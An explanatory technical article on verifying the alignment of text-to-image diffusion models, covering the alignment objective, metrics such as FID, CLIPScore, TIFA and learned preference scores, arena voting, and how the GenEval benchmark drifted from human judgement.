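# Can the alignment of diffusion models be verified? Benchmark gains and behaviour in use

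## Diffusion models, alignment and what verification would require

Diffusion models are machine-learning systems that generate data by removing noise in many small steps. They are best known for turning written descriptions into images, but researchers also use them to generate video, sound, three-dimensional shapes and candidate drug molecules. A model that has only learned to imitate its training data will often ignore part of a request, or produce something ugly or harmful, so developers tune it further in a process called alignment. Papers on alignment report scores on standard tests, and anyone who releases, buys or regulates a model needs to know what those scores show about its behaviour in public use. Verifying alignment, in the strict sense, means showing with a stated confidence that a model has a stated property over a stated range of uses.

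### How a text-to-image model works

Training starts from real images. A fixed procedure, the forward process, adds a little random noise to an image, then a little more, for hundreds of steps, until nothing of the image remains. The noisy image at step t has a simple formula, which Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, give in distributional form:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

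Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network receives xₜ and the step number and predicts ε. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. After training on enough images, the network can estimate which part of a picture is noise at any noise level.

Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat, usually a few dozen times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Many systems run it on a compressed version of the image to save computing, and a separate network then expands the result into pixels.

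Most recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It draws a straight line between each training image and a noise sample, and trains the network to predict the velocity along that line. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that both methods pair a noising process with its reversal. Statements below about one therefore apply to the other unless otherwise noted.

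A text encoder, itself a network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers called an embedding. The denoising network takes the embedding as an extra input at every step, so its noise estimate depends on the prompt. The prompt's effect tends to be weak on its own, and classifier-free guidance strengthens it. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without. The sampler starts from the estimate without the prompt and moves towards the other and beyond it, by a factor called the guidance scale, which the user or the service sets. A higher scale gives images that follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

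The seed is the number that initialises the random-number generator and so fixes the starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual flow-matching sampler adds no further randomness, so the same prompt, settings and seed reproduce the same image. Another seed gives another image. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over images, and a user sees one draw from it.

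### What alignment changes

Preference alignment tunes a model so that its outputs match what people intend and like. Someone who asks for three apples should get three, in a picture they would choose over the alternatives. Safety alignment tunes a model to avoid harmful content, even when the prompt asks for it. The two overlap in practice, and at least one preference dataset scores harmlessness as well as aesthetics, but they need different evidence. A preference gain means that people pick the new model's image more often than the old one's, so an occasional dull picture matters little. A safety claim concerns rare failures, including those that people write prompts to cause, so an average over ordinary prompts is weak evidence for it.

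Much of the tuning, of either kind, aims at some version of one objective:

maximise E[ r(c, x) ] − β · KL( p_θ(·|c) ‖ p_ref(·|c) )

- c is a prompt, drawn from a prompt distribution ρ, and x is an image that the model generates for it.
- r(c, x) is the reward, a number for how good x is as a response to c. It usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which images people prefer, and sometimes from a rule such as counting objects.
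- E is the average over prompts and over the images generated for them.
- p_θ(·|c) is the distribution of images from the model under tuning, with θ standing for its adjustable weights. p_ref(·|c) is the same thing for the base model, which stays frozen.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over images from the tuned model, of log( p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model favours images that were improbable under the base model.
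- β, a positive number, is the price of moving away from the base model.

For each prompt the objective has an exact solution, which Lai and colleagues derive in their chapter on preference tuning:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp( r(c, x) / β ) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows that ideal tuning of this kind reweights the base model's images without removing any, as long as the reward is finite. Suppose that for some prompt the base model produces a harmful image once in 100 tries, and that the reward for harmful images is 5 points below the reward for all others. With β = 1, the optimum cuts the odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the model produces a harmful image about once in 14,700 tries. With β = 0.5, it does so about once in 2.2 million. Real training also stops short of the optimum, and a reward model may give the harmful image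 a good score.

Lai and colleagues note that a small β concentrates the model on high-reward images, which reduces diversity and makes reward hacking more likely, where the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. They add that a large β keeps the model close to the base and limits the gain. According to Wu and colleagues, two early methods differed on the KL term: DDPO maximised the reward without one, while DPOK included it and produced better images with it than without.

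Prompts also enter the objective only through ρ, so the objective does not constrain the model on prompts that ρ leaves out. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the training generalises.

There are three main ways to align a diffusion model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the denoising paths behind high-scoring images more probable. Direct preference optimisation, adapted for diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO, needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of images, raising the probability of the one people preferred relative to the one they rejected. Steering at generation time leaves the weights unchanged and alters the prompt, the starting noise or the denoising path. Verification then has to cover the whole running system, because anyone who copies the weights without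 the steering gets the unaligned model.

### What the usual scores measure

One of the most widely used measures of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an earlier kind of image generator. The procedure generates 50,000 images, passes them through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers for each image. It then computes the mean m and covariance C of those numbers, does the same for a reference set of real images (m_w and C_w), and takes

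FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½ )

A lower FID means the two sets are closer. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads, a case that *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as noise, blur or black rectangles are added to real photographs, so it detects severe damage, but the formula does not take the prompt into account.

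FID has also become unreliable for comparing the best image generators. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the real validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, score 1.68 against the training photographs, while several recent generators have reported scores of about 1.5 or less. Lower is better, so these generators score better than real photographs, yet people can still tell their images from photographs. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares two recent models with FIDs of 1.24 and 1.48 and finds the first model worse on every other metric it tried.

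A bigger problem for alignment is that FID can get worse as preference scores improve. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, discuss Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, with captions and photographs from the COCO collection as the reference. Raising the guidance scale, or in some tests the number of denoising steps, improves ImageReward (a learned preference score) but worsens FID. Lee and Kim split the distance into separate directions in feature space and found that two thirds of the increase from extra steps lay along one direction, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The extra steps raised FID by moving the images further from COCO's cluttered scenes.

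CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another so that matching pairs point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) defined the score in *CLIPScore* as 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are the text and image vectors and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They built it to grade captions written for photographs, and researchers later used it to grade images made from prompts. In a test where one noun in a correct caption had been swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. That is good for a measure that takes little compute, but the test concerned which objects are present. It is harder to recover from a single vector how many objects there are, or which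 colour belongs to which object.

Question-answering scores break the prompt into parts and check the image for each one. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to list the elements of a prompt (objects, counts, colours, spatial relations and so on) and write two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the element as the answer. A second language model discards questions whose answers do not follow from the prompt. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it answers correctly. On 800 images that people had rated for faithfulness to the prompt, the score's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore (1 would mean identical rankings).

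The prompt "three red apples beside a blue cup" has six elements (three, red, apples, beside, blue, cup), so it can produce up to twelve questions. The table shows the case in which all twelve pass the filter and the question-answering model makes no mistakes.

| What the image shows | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA-type score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four red apples beside a blue cup | No link to the prompt | Little or no drop | 10 of 12 |
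| Three blue apples beside a red cup | No link to the prompt | Unreliable: same objects, same colours | 8 of 12 |
| Three red apples, no cup | No link to the prompt | Probably a clear drop | 6 of 12 |
| The right scene, badly blurred | Rises if many images share the fault | Uncertain | 12 of 12 while the objects stay recognisable |
| The right scene, with a graphic injury in the background | Practically no effect from one image | Perhaps a small drop | 12 of 12 |

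The last row shows why none of these measures can replace a safety test. FID compares sets of images, CLIPScore measures overall resemblance between image and prompt, and the TIFA questions all come from the prompt, so they don't cover content that nobody requested.

As the first row shows, a model that painted four apples every time would score 0.83 on this prompt, even though every user who wanted three would get the wrong picture. The assumption that the question-answering model makes no errors is also generous. The best of the five models that Hu and colleagues tried agreed with human answers on 84.5% of questions. If its errors were independent, a perfect image would get twelve out of twelve only about 13% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster and a flawless image is easier to read than the flawed ones in that test. Still, a single image's score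 is noisy, and the method's correlation with human judgments comes from ranking many images.

### The four parts of a verification claim

A benchmark result has the form "the model scored 0.83". A claim that someone could verify looks more like this: when people ask for one to four objects of a named colour beside another object, at most 2% of the images contain the wrong number, by the majority verdict of three human judges. In symbols,

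Pr[ J(c, x) = fail ] ≤ δ, with c drawn from ρ and x drawn from p_θ(·|c)

A claim that a diffusion model is aligned must specify four things: the property, the prompt distribution ρ, the judge J and the tolerated failure rate δ. If any of them is missing, the claim has no definite truth value.

The property has to be something an image either has or lacks, because an average of partial credits, like the 0.83 above, does not show how many images are wrong. Judges also agree more about narrow properties. When Hu and colleagues had annotators rate on a five-point scale whether an image matched its text, agreement between them was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. When annotators answered specific multiple-choice questions about images, it was 0.88. The tasks and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect more agreement on a question like "how many dogs?"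 because it leaves less room for opinion than a rating of the overall match.

The mix of prompts can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of model. In the TIFA benchmark, about half of the 4,081 prompts are captions of real photographs, and the rest come from collections designed to challenge image generators, with prompts such as "a blue apple". Stable Diffusion models were more accurate on the captions. Scores also fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals or foods. A developer could therefore raise or lower an unchanged model's score by changing the mix, even if the measurement were honest.

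The judge's error rate limits what it can certify. A question-answering model that disagrees with people on 15% of questions cannot by itself support a claim about a 2% failure rate, since its mistakes would outnumber the failures it is meant to count. Evaluators must measure those mistakes against human verdicts and correct for them, and repeat this when the image model changes. The problem is worse if the judge also served as the training reward. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, warn that scoring a model with the reward model it was tuned on can inflate the score without improving alignment.

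The tolerable failure rate has to be decided from the consequences of failure and can't be derived from test scores. A service that makes a million images a day and fails once in 10,000 produces 100 failures a day. That rate would be excellent if the failures were miscounted apples, but scandalous if they were sexual images of real people.

All four parts raise the question of what exactly is being tested. The distribution p_θ(·|c) depends on the guidance scale, the number of steps and the sampler as well as on the weights, and Lee and Kim's examples show that changing the first two alone can shift scores. In a deployed system, a prompt rewriter and filters change the distribution further, so a claim proved for one configuration may not hold for another.

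### Why diffusion makes such a claim hard to check

The text encoder of CLIP, which the early Stable Diffusion models use, has a vocabulary of about 49,000 word pieces, so there are roughly 8 × 10⁴⁶ possible prompts of ten pieces. Nearly all are gibberish, but users can type gibberish, and even the sensible prompts are far too many to enumerate. There is also no natural choice of ρ, because the mix of requests depends on who the users are and changes when the news changes or when a trick for evading a filter spreads. Any test set is a sample from a distribution its makers chose, so we can only assume that its results will hold for next month's requests.

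Each prompt has its own distribution of outputs. Suppose a prompt yields a harmful image once in 1,000 seeds. If a test draws four images for it, all four will be clean 99.6% of the time, but if a million users each generated one image from that prompt, about a thousand would get a harmful one. An overall failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails on one seed in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred fails on every seed. These risks are very different, because an attacker who finds a prompt that always fails can use it at will. A test with one image per prompt cannot distinguish between them.

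One might hope to skip the sampling and compute from the weights how probable a bad image is. Language models come close to allowing this for a given text: they output a probability for each successive token, and the product is the probability of the whole. A diffusion model has no such running product for the finished image. Many denoising paths can end in the same picture, and its exact probability requires a sum over all of them. The deterministic version of the sampler offers another way, which is to trace the image back to the noise it came from and add up, along the path, how much the flow spreads or squeezes nearby points:

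log p(x₀) = log p(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v(xₜ, t) dt, with t running from the image (0) to pure noise (T)

Here v is the velocity field and ∇·v its divergence, which involves a derivative for every dimension of the image at every step. Lai and colleagues call the calculation computationally intensive and give this as a reason direct preference optimisation had to be reworked for diffusion models. The KL term in the alignment objective is difficult to calculate for the same reason. DPOK, for example, penalises the sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step, which is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. A small bound shows that the tuned model has stayed close to its base model, but a large bound does not show how far it has moved.

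Even an exact likelihood that required no compute would not by itself give the failure rate. It would give the probability density at one image, while the failure rate is the total probability of all the images the judge would reject, a set that nobody can specify in pixels. In practice, testers sample images and count the failures, and they need more samples to rule out rarer failures.

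## Learned preference scores and live human votes

Paying people to judge every image a test samples is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a reward model instead, as the training target, as the metric in the paper that reports the result, or as both. Public voting sites, by contrast, collect fresh human choices about each new model.

### Whose choices the scores contain

PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, three learned scores from 2023, remain common in alignment papers. They differ mainly in who wrote the prompts and who judged the images.

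PickScore is trained on choices made by volunteers. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the website that collected them, which the researchers advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A visitor types a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the visitor changes the prompt. The training set holds 583,747 choices, made by 4,375 people on 37,523 prompts. The person choosing is also the person who wanted the image, which is an advantage over hired labour, but nobody controlled who took part.

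*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users had typed into Stable Diffusion. Workers from a data-annotation company rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. The 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs of ranked images.

*Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) has the largest dataset of the three and the fewest known judges, with about 798,000 pairwise choices from 57 contractors. Some prompts are captions of COCO photographs. The rest come from DiffusionDB, where users tend to add style tags (about 15% of the original prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski), so the team had ChatGPT rewrite them as plain sentences. The rewritten prompts are easier to judge but differ from what users typed.

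The preferences in these datasets tend to favour attractive images. Under the HPS v2 guidelines, annotators were supposed to rank a clean, attractive image above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranks a more attractive image first than CLIP does, sometimes one that is less faithful to the prompt. Either score can therefore rise even if a model gets no better at following prompts.

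### From choices to a score

All three scores rest on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each image a number r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the network gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.2, the difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a person picks A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training then raises the score of the chosen image and lowers the other, and the correction is larger when the network gave the actual choice a lower probability. After training on several hundred thousand pairs, the network can score images that nobody has compared.

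The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, and both images always share a prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. The choices therefore show which image was preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. If a user wanted three apples and both images show four, one of them still wins. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural threshold for acceptability, so it cannot provide a failure rate.

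### How well the scores travel

Liu and colleagues tabulated how often each scorer gives the higher score to the image people preferred. The table below shows their percentages for the three scorers, along with the human agreement that the datasets' makers measured.

| | ImageReward's data | HPS v2's data | Pick-a-Pic | Picsart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 (own) | 70.6 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
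| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 (own) | 67.4 | 59.4 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 (own) | 62.6 |
| One person predicting another | 65.3 | 78.1 | 68.0 | – |

PickScore's accuracy falls from 70.5% on its own data to 62.9% on ImageReward's, and HPS v2's falls from 83.3% on its own data to 59.4% on Picsart's. Much of this spread comes from differences between the datasets, and PickScore is more accurate on the HPS v2 data than on its own. People agree with each other far more often on the HPS v2 pairs than on the ImageReward pairs, so the HPS v2 pairs are easier to predict. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's own dataset, a scorer gets half a point when either it or the user declares a tie but not both, so guessing earns 56.8%. The Picsart data record how often users of an editing platform reworked an image, which may reflect its usefulness as raw material more than its quality.

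It is fairer to compare scores within one column, where both models are tested on the same data. PickScore leads HPS v2 by 3.1 points on Pick-a-Pic but trails it by 3.5 on the HPS v2 data. This reversal is better evidence that each model has an advantage on its own dataset. I would not rely on the exact size of either lead, because the Pick-a-Pic test has only 500 examples, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points, and Wu, Hao and colleagues tuned their training settings to maximise accuracy on the HPS v2 test set.

 

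The advantage scorers have on their own data is clearest for Picsart, where a scorer trained on that platform's choices gets 69.7% and the next best, PickScore, gets 62.6%. ImageReward is an exception, since HPS v2 and two later scorers beat it on its own test set. That test set is also unusual because Xu and colleagues drew it from the annotators who agreed most with the researchers.

The bigger problem in scoring a new image model is that the scorer's training pairs come from older models. Wu, Hao and colleagues tested HPS v2 on images from five generators absent from its training data, but all five score below Stable Diffusion 1.4 on their own benchmark, so the test didn't cover stronger models. Such data seem to age quickly. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made the newer SDXL worse, possibly because the dataset's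 images were poorer than SDXL's own. A scorer that learned to separate poor images from decent ones may not reliably rank two excellent ones. New prompts carry a similar risk, and Wu, Hao and colleagues say their prompts overlook logos and graphic design.

Later reward models vary the source and amount of feedback. According to Liu and colleagues, MPS learned from 210 crowd workers who judged aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality separately. Its accuracy is 67.5% on ImageReward's data and 83.5% on HPS v2's, slightly higher than that of the scorer built for each dataset. VP-Score replaces the human annotators with GPT-4 Vision and does about as well as scorers trained on human choices. VisionReward also scores aspects separately, and extends this to video. Separate scores at least let an evaluator see when images look better but match the prompt less closely.

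### Diffusion-DPO and the circular test

Diffusion-DPO, published in 2023, doesn't need a reward model because the formula for the optimum of the alignment objective can be rearranged to give the reward. The reward then depends on the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an image to the base model's. The method puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant Z(c), which is hard to compute, cancels because both images share a prompt.

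The probabilities themselves are too expensive to compute, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes denoising errors. Training takes a preferred image w and a rejected image l, adds noise to both, and has the tuned and the frozen network predict that noise. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( −B · (Δ_w − Δ_l) ) ], where Δ = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, c, t)‖²

- σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) is the Bradley–Terry curve.
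- Δ is the tuned network's squared error minus the base network's, so a negative value means that the tuned network denoises this image better.
- B is a positive constant that absorbs β, the number of steps and a weighting.

The loss falls when the tuned network improves on the preferred image relative to the rejected one. At the start, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose B is 1,000 and training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.001 and raises it on the rejected image by 0.001. Then σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss would be the same if both errors had risen, by 0.001 on the preferred image and 0.003 on the rejected one. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that preferred images have become more probable. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*,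 treat a decline in the probability of preferred images as a known problem and argue that replacing KL with a different divergence reduces it.

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that the developers of Diffusion-DPO tuned SDXL 1.0 on more than 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. In their human evaluation, raters preferred the tuned model to the original for both visual appeal and match to the prompt. Those raters were more independent of the training data than PickScore, which was trained on an earlier release of the same dataset. Because the tuned model and PickScore learned from much the same human choices, testing one with the other is circular even if the model was never trained on PickScore itself. Any quirk in those choices, such as a preference for saturated colours among the site's visitors, would raise the score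 along with any real improvement.

In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present DMPO, which they trained on 851,293 pairs from the updated Pick-a-Pic. They report in the abstract that DMPO outperforms all existing baselines "by at least 64.6% in PickScore". This figure is a win rate, which counts a tiny lead the same as a large one. DMPO was compared with supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains the model to imitate dataset images. Each produced an image for roughly 1,600 prompts from the PartiPrompts collection, and DMPO's image had the higher PickScore 64.6% of the time. Equal models would get 50%. DMPO's average PickScore was 0.2205, against 0.2172 for supervised fine-tuning, a difference of 1.5%.

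Li and colleagues also report results from other automatic evaluators for the same comparison and for a second one between DMPO and Diffusion-DPO with SDXL as the base model. The table gives DMPO's win rates on PartiPrompts, in per cent.

| Judge | Against supervised fine-tuning (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Against Diffusion-DPO (SDXL) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| HPS v2 | 51.3 | 61.9 |
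| CLIP | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor (ignores the prompt) | 51.7 | 45.6 |
| ImageReward | 56.0 | 52.1 |

In the first comparison, PickScore shows a much larger lead than any other metric, and the HPS v2 result, from 1,600 prompts, is hard to distinguish from chance. The "at least 64.6%" claim also holds only for the smaller base model. With SDXL, DMPO's PickScore win rate over Diffusion-DPO is between 51% and 56% on the three prompt sets. The rival methods had also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so they had the same advantage under PickScore, which cannot show whether the 64.6% means that DMPO makes better images or that it fits that dataset's choices more closely.

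None of this casts doubt on DMPO's improvement over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. DMPO scores higher with all five judges, in 62% to 83% of comparisons on PartiPrompts. In a blind study with 500 image pairs and 1,500 judgments, people also preferred it to the base model and every rival. Each rival appeared in only 100 pairs, though, so the study can establish a clear preference but not a small one.

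For a model tuned on Pick-a-Pic, HPS v2 is closer to a held-out metric than PickScore, because its training data records different people's choices. It is still not fully independent of PickScore, since both were fine-tuned from the same large version of CLIP and may share its trouble with counting and with matching colours to objects. Both scores may therefore rise while a fault that neither detects gets worse.

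### How voting arenas work

Live voting avoids several of these problems, because the judges are people and the models are current. On LMArena, the best-known site, a visitor enters a prompt, sees images from two unnamed models, and votes before learning which is which. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with one unit of r equal to about 174 Elo points. A 30-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model's image in about 54% of contests, and a 100-point lead means 64%. Distinguishing a 54% win rate from an even match takes roughly 500 decisive votes between the two models.

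That precision is hard to reach with a small arena. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on an open image generator, describes an arena that the generator's developers built because they had no access to the public one. They collected just over 4,000 votes on nine models. If the votes had been spread evenly, without ties, the 95% margin of error on the gap between any two models would be about 30 points.

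The prompts also differ between arenas. LMArena's come from whoever visits, so they are real requests but not a sample of any defined public. The Boogu developers had a vision-language model write 1,200 prompts in Chinese and English, divided among photographic images, text rendering and stylised art. They set the mix in advance at 30% short, 40% medium and 30% long prompts, with 27 imagined users ranging from novice to professional. This makes ρ explicit, which most tests don't do, but it is still the developers' guess about demand. Their ratings correlated at 0.986 with LMArena's and put the models in the same order, which supports the method, though only models that LMArena had also rated could be compared.

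### Arena rankings against fixed benchmarks

The same report compares LMArena ratings with two widely used automatic benchmarks: GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, and DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. Of six recent models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had the highest human rating but ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. Similarly, one of the developers' own experimental configurations scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the version they released, which they considered stronger, scored 0.85.

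They offer three explanations: the benchmarks test narrow skills that differ from real use, the best models score too close to the maximum to separate, and test prompts have leaked into training data. All are plausible, but a comparison of six models cannot show which explanation matters most, and a developer whose released model scores 0.85 has some interest in discounting the benchmark. It is also possible that when a prompt asks for three apples, a voter prefers a beautiful picture with four to a dull one with three, while GenEval is meant to reward the correct count. The reversal shows that a GenEval rank does not predict popularity, but not that the more popular model counts better.

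Newer automatic tests can match human votes more closely. On Qwen-Image-Bench, which scores quality, aesthetics, alignment, realism and creativity, GPT-Image-2 ranks first with both Chinese and English prompts. Agreement is weaker among middle-ranked models, so a buyer's choice between them can depend on which test they consult. Seedream-5.0-Lite, a closed model, scores about four points above Boogu's fast model with prompt rewriting, yet in the Boogu developers' own arena only GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-Pro finished ahead of the Boogu models.

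### What votes miss

In the Boogu arena, voters could mark a tie as good or bad, but an Elo rating treats two successes the same as two failures. If every model on a leaderboard drew hands badly, the ratings would be the same as if every model drew them well.

Rare failures also have almost no effect on a model's place in the ranking, even when they are too serious for a company to responsibly ignore. Each of the nine models took part in roughly 890 contests. If one of them produced a grossly offensive image once in 1,000 tries, there would be a 41% chance that no voter saw one. If a voter did see one, the lost vote would lower the model's rating by less than a point.

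Preference data contain little about safety because their makers tried to keep harmful material out. Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of phrases and banned users who generated sexual content. Wu, Hao and colleagues filtered the DiffusionDB prompts for unsafe content, then ran them through the safety checker of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. A scorer trained on such data therefore gets few examples of the requests that a safety test covers. Voting could even favour harmful output. When someone asks for a harmful image, a model that supplies it will probably beat one that refuses, because the voter is the person who asked for it.

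Both votes and scores also average over people who want different things. When Wu, Hao and colleagues had people compare images from two similar versions of Stable Diffusion, two annotators agreed only 65% of the time. That implies the less popular image in a pair got, on average, at least 22% of the choices. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste as well as from carelessness or indifference. If 60 people in 100 prefer a glossy style and 40 prefer a plain one, the Bradley–Terry difference between the styles is only 0.41, but a model tuned hard towards the higher score will give all 100 the glossy style.

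*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who made the most choices, and tests it on 50 withheld choices per user. This treats disagreement between users as information about each user's taste, an idea that proposals for pluralistic alignment take further. The method needs a long record of choices from each person, so someone who makes only a few images a year will still get results based on average taste. With 50 test choices, the standard error on any one user's accuracy is about seven points.

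## GenEval: how an automatic judge drifted from human judgement

The GenEval benchmark uses software to check specific facts about an image, such as whether it contains three apples, rather than whether people like it. It relies on an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture. Developers have reported GenEval scores for many of their models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image. The results matched human judgement fairly well when the benchmark came out in 2023, but by late 2025 it was marking many correct images as wrong. This is an example of benchmark drift, in which a fixed automatic judge agrees less and less with people as the image models change.

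### How GenEval marks an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, generated 553 prompts from six templates.

| Category | Prompts | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a backpack | The detector finds the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork | It finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four microwaves | It finds exactly that number |
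| Colour | 94 | a photo of a blue carrot | CLIP picks the right colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cake below a baseball bat | The boxes around the objects have the right relative position |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | a photo of a white toilet and a red apple | CLIP picks the right colour for each |

All the objects come from the 80 categories labelled in COCO, and the detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO's photographs. It outputs a box, an outline, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each object it finds. GenEval keeps objects with a confidence above 0.3, but requires 0.9 on counting prompts, where the detector tended to report extra copies.

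To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose between captions such as "a photo of a blue carrot" and "a photo of a red carrot". To check a position, it compares the centres of the two boxes, which must lie a minimum distance apart.

An image passes only if every check succeeds, so GenEval, unlike TIFA, gives no partial credit. The overall score is the average of the six categories' pass rates.

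Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's verdicts with human ones on 1,200 images, each judged by five annotators. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, with the best possible pass mark for each category, agreed with the annotators 80% of the time overall and 87% of the time on the unanimous images. GenEval's overall advantage was therefore small, but it led by 22 points on counting.

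Two thirds of the images came from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL. The rest were existing web images that a search had matched to the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues already knew that the detector performed poorly on overlapping objects and clip art, and that holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

### The 2025 audit

In *GenEval 2* (December 2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues published a new comparison of GenEval with human judgement. They generated an image for every GenEval prompt with each of eight models released since 2022. For six of the models, they made a second set from prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions. Three annotators then said whether each image matched the original prompt, and the majority decided. This took 23,226 annotations.

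The table gives the results without rewriting, in per cent. The gaps come from unrounded scores, and the last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap if GenEval misjudged 17% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3-medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
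| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana), while GenEval passed 82.1%. People accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four models in the table. GenEval therefore has little room left to separate good models, although its own scores of 80% to 87% for those four make it look as if there is plenty.

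### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues trace the errors to COCO, the set of photographs the detector was trained on. Dining tables in COCO are usually shown from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a plain dining table, the detector labelled it a bench. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or in someone's hand, so when Bagel correctly placed one above a bus, the detector labelled it a bird. Older models produced images closer to those in COCO, and the detector recognised more of them.

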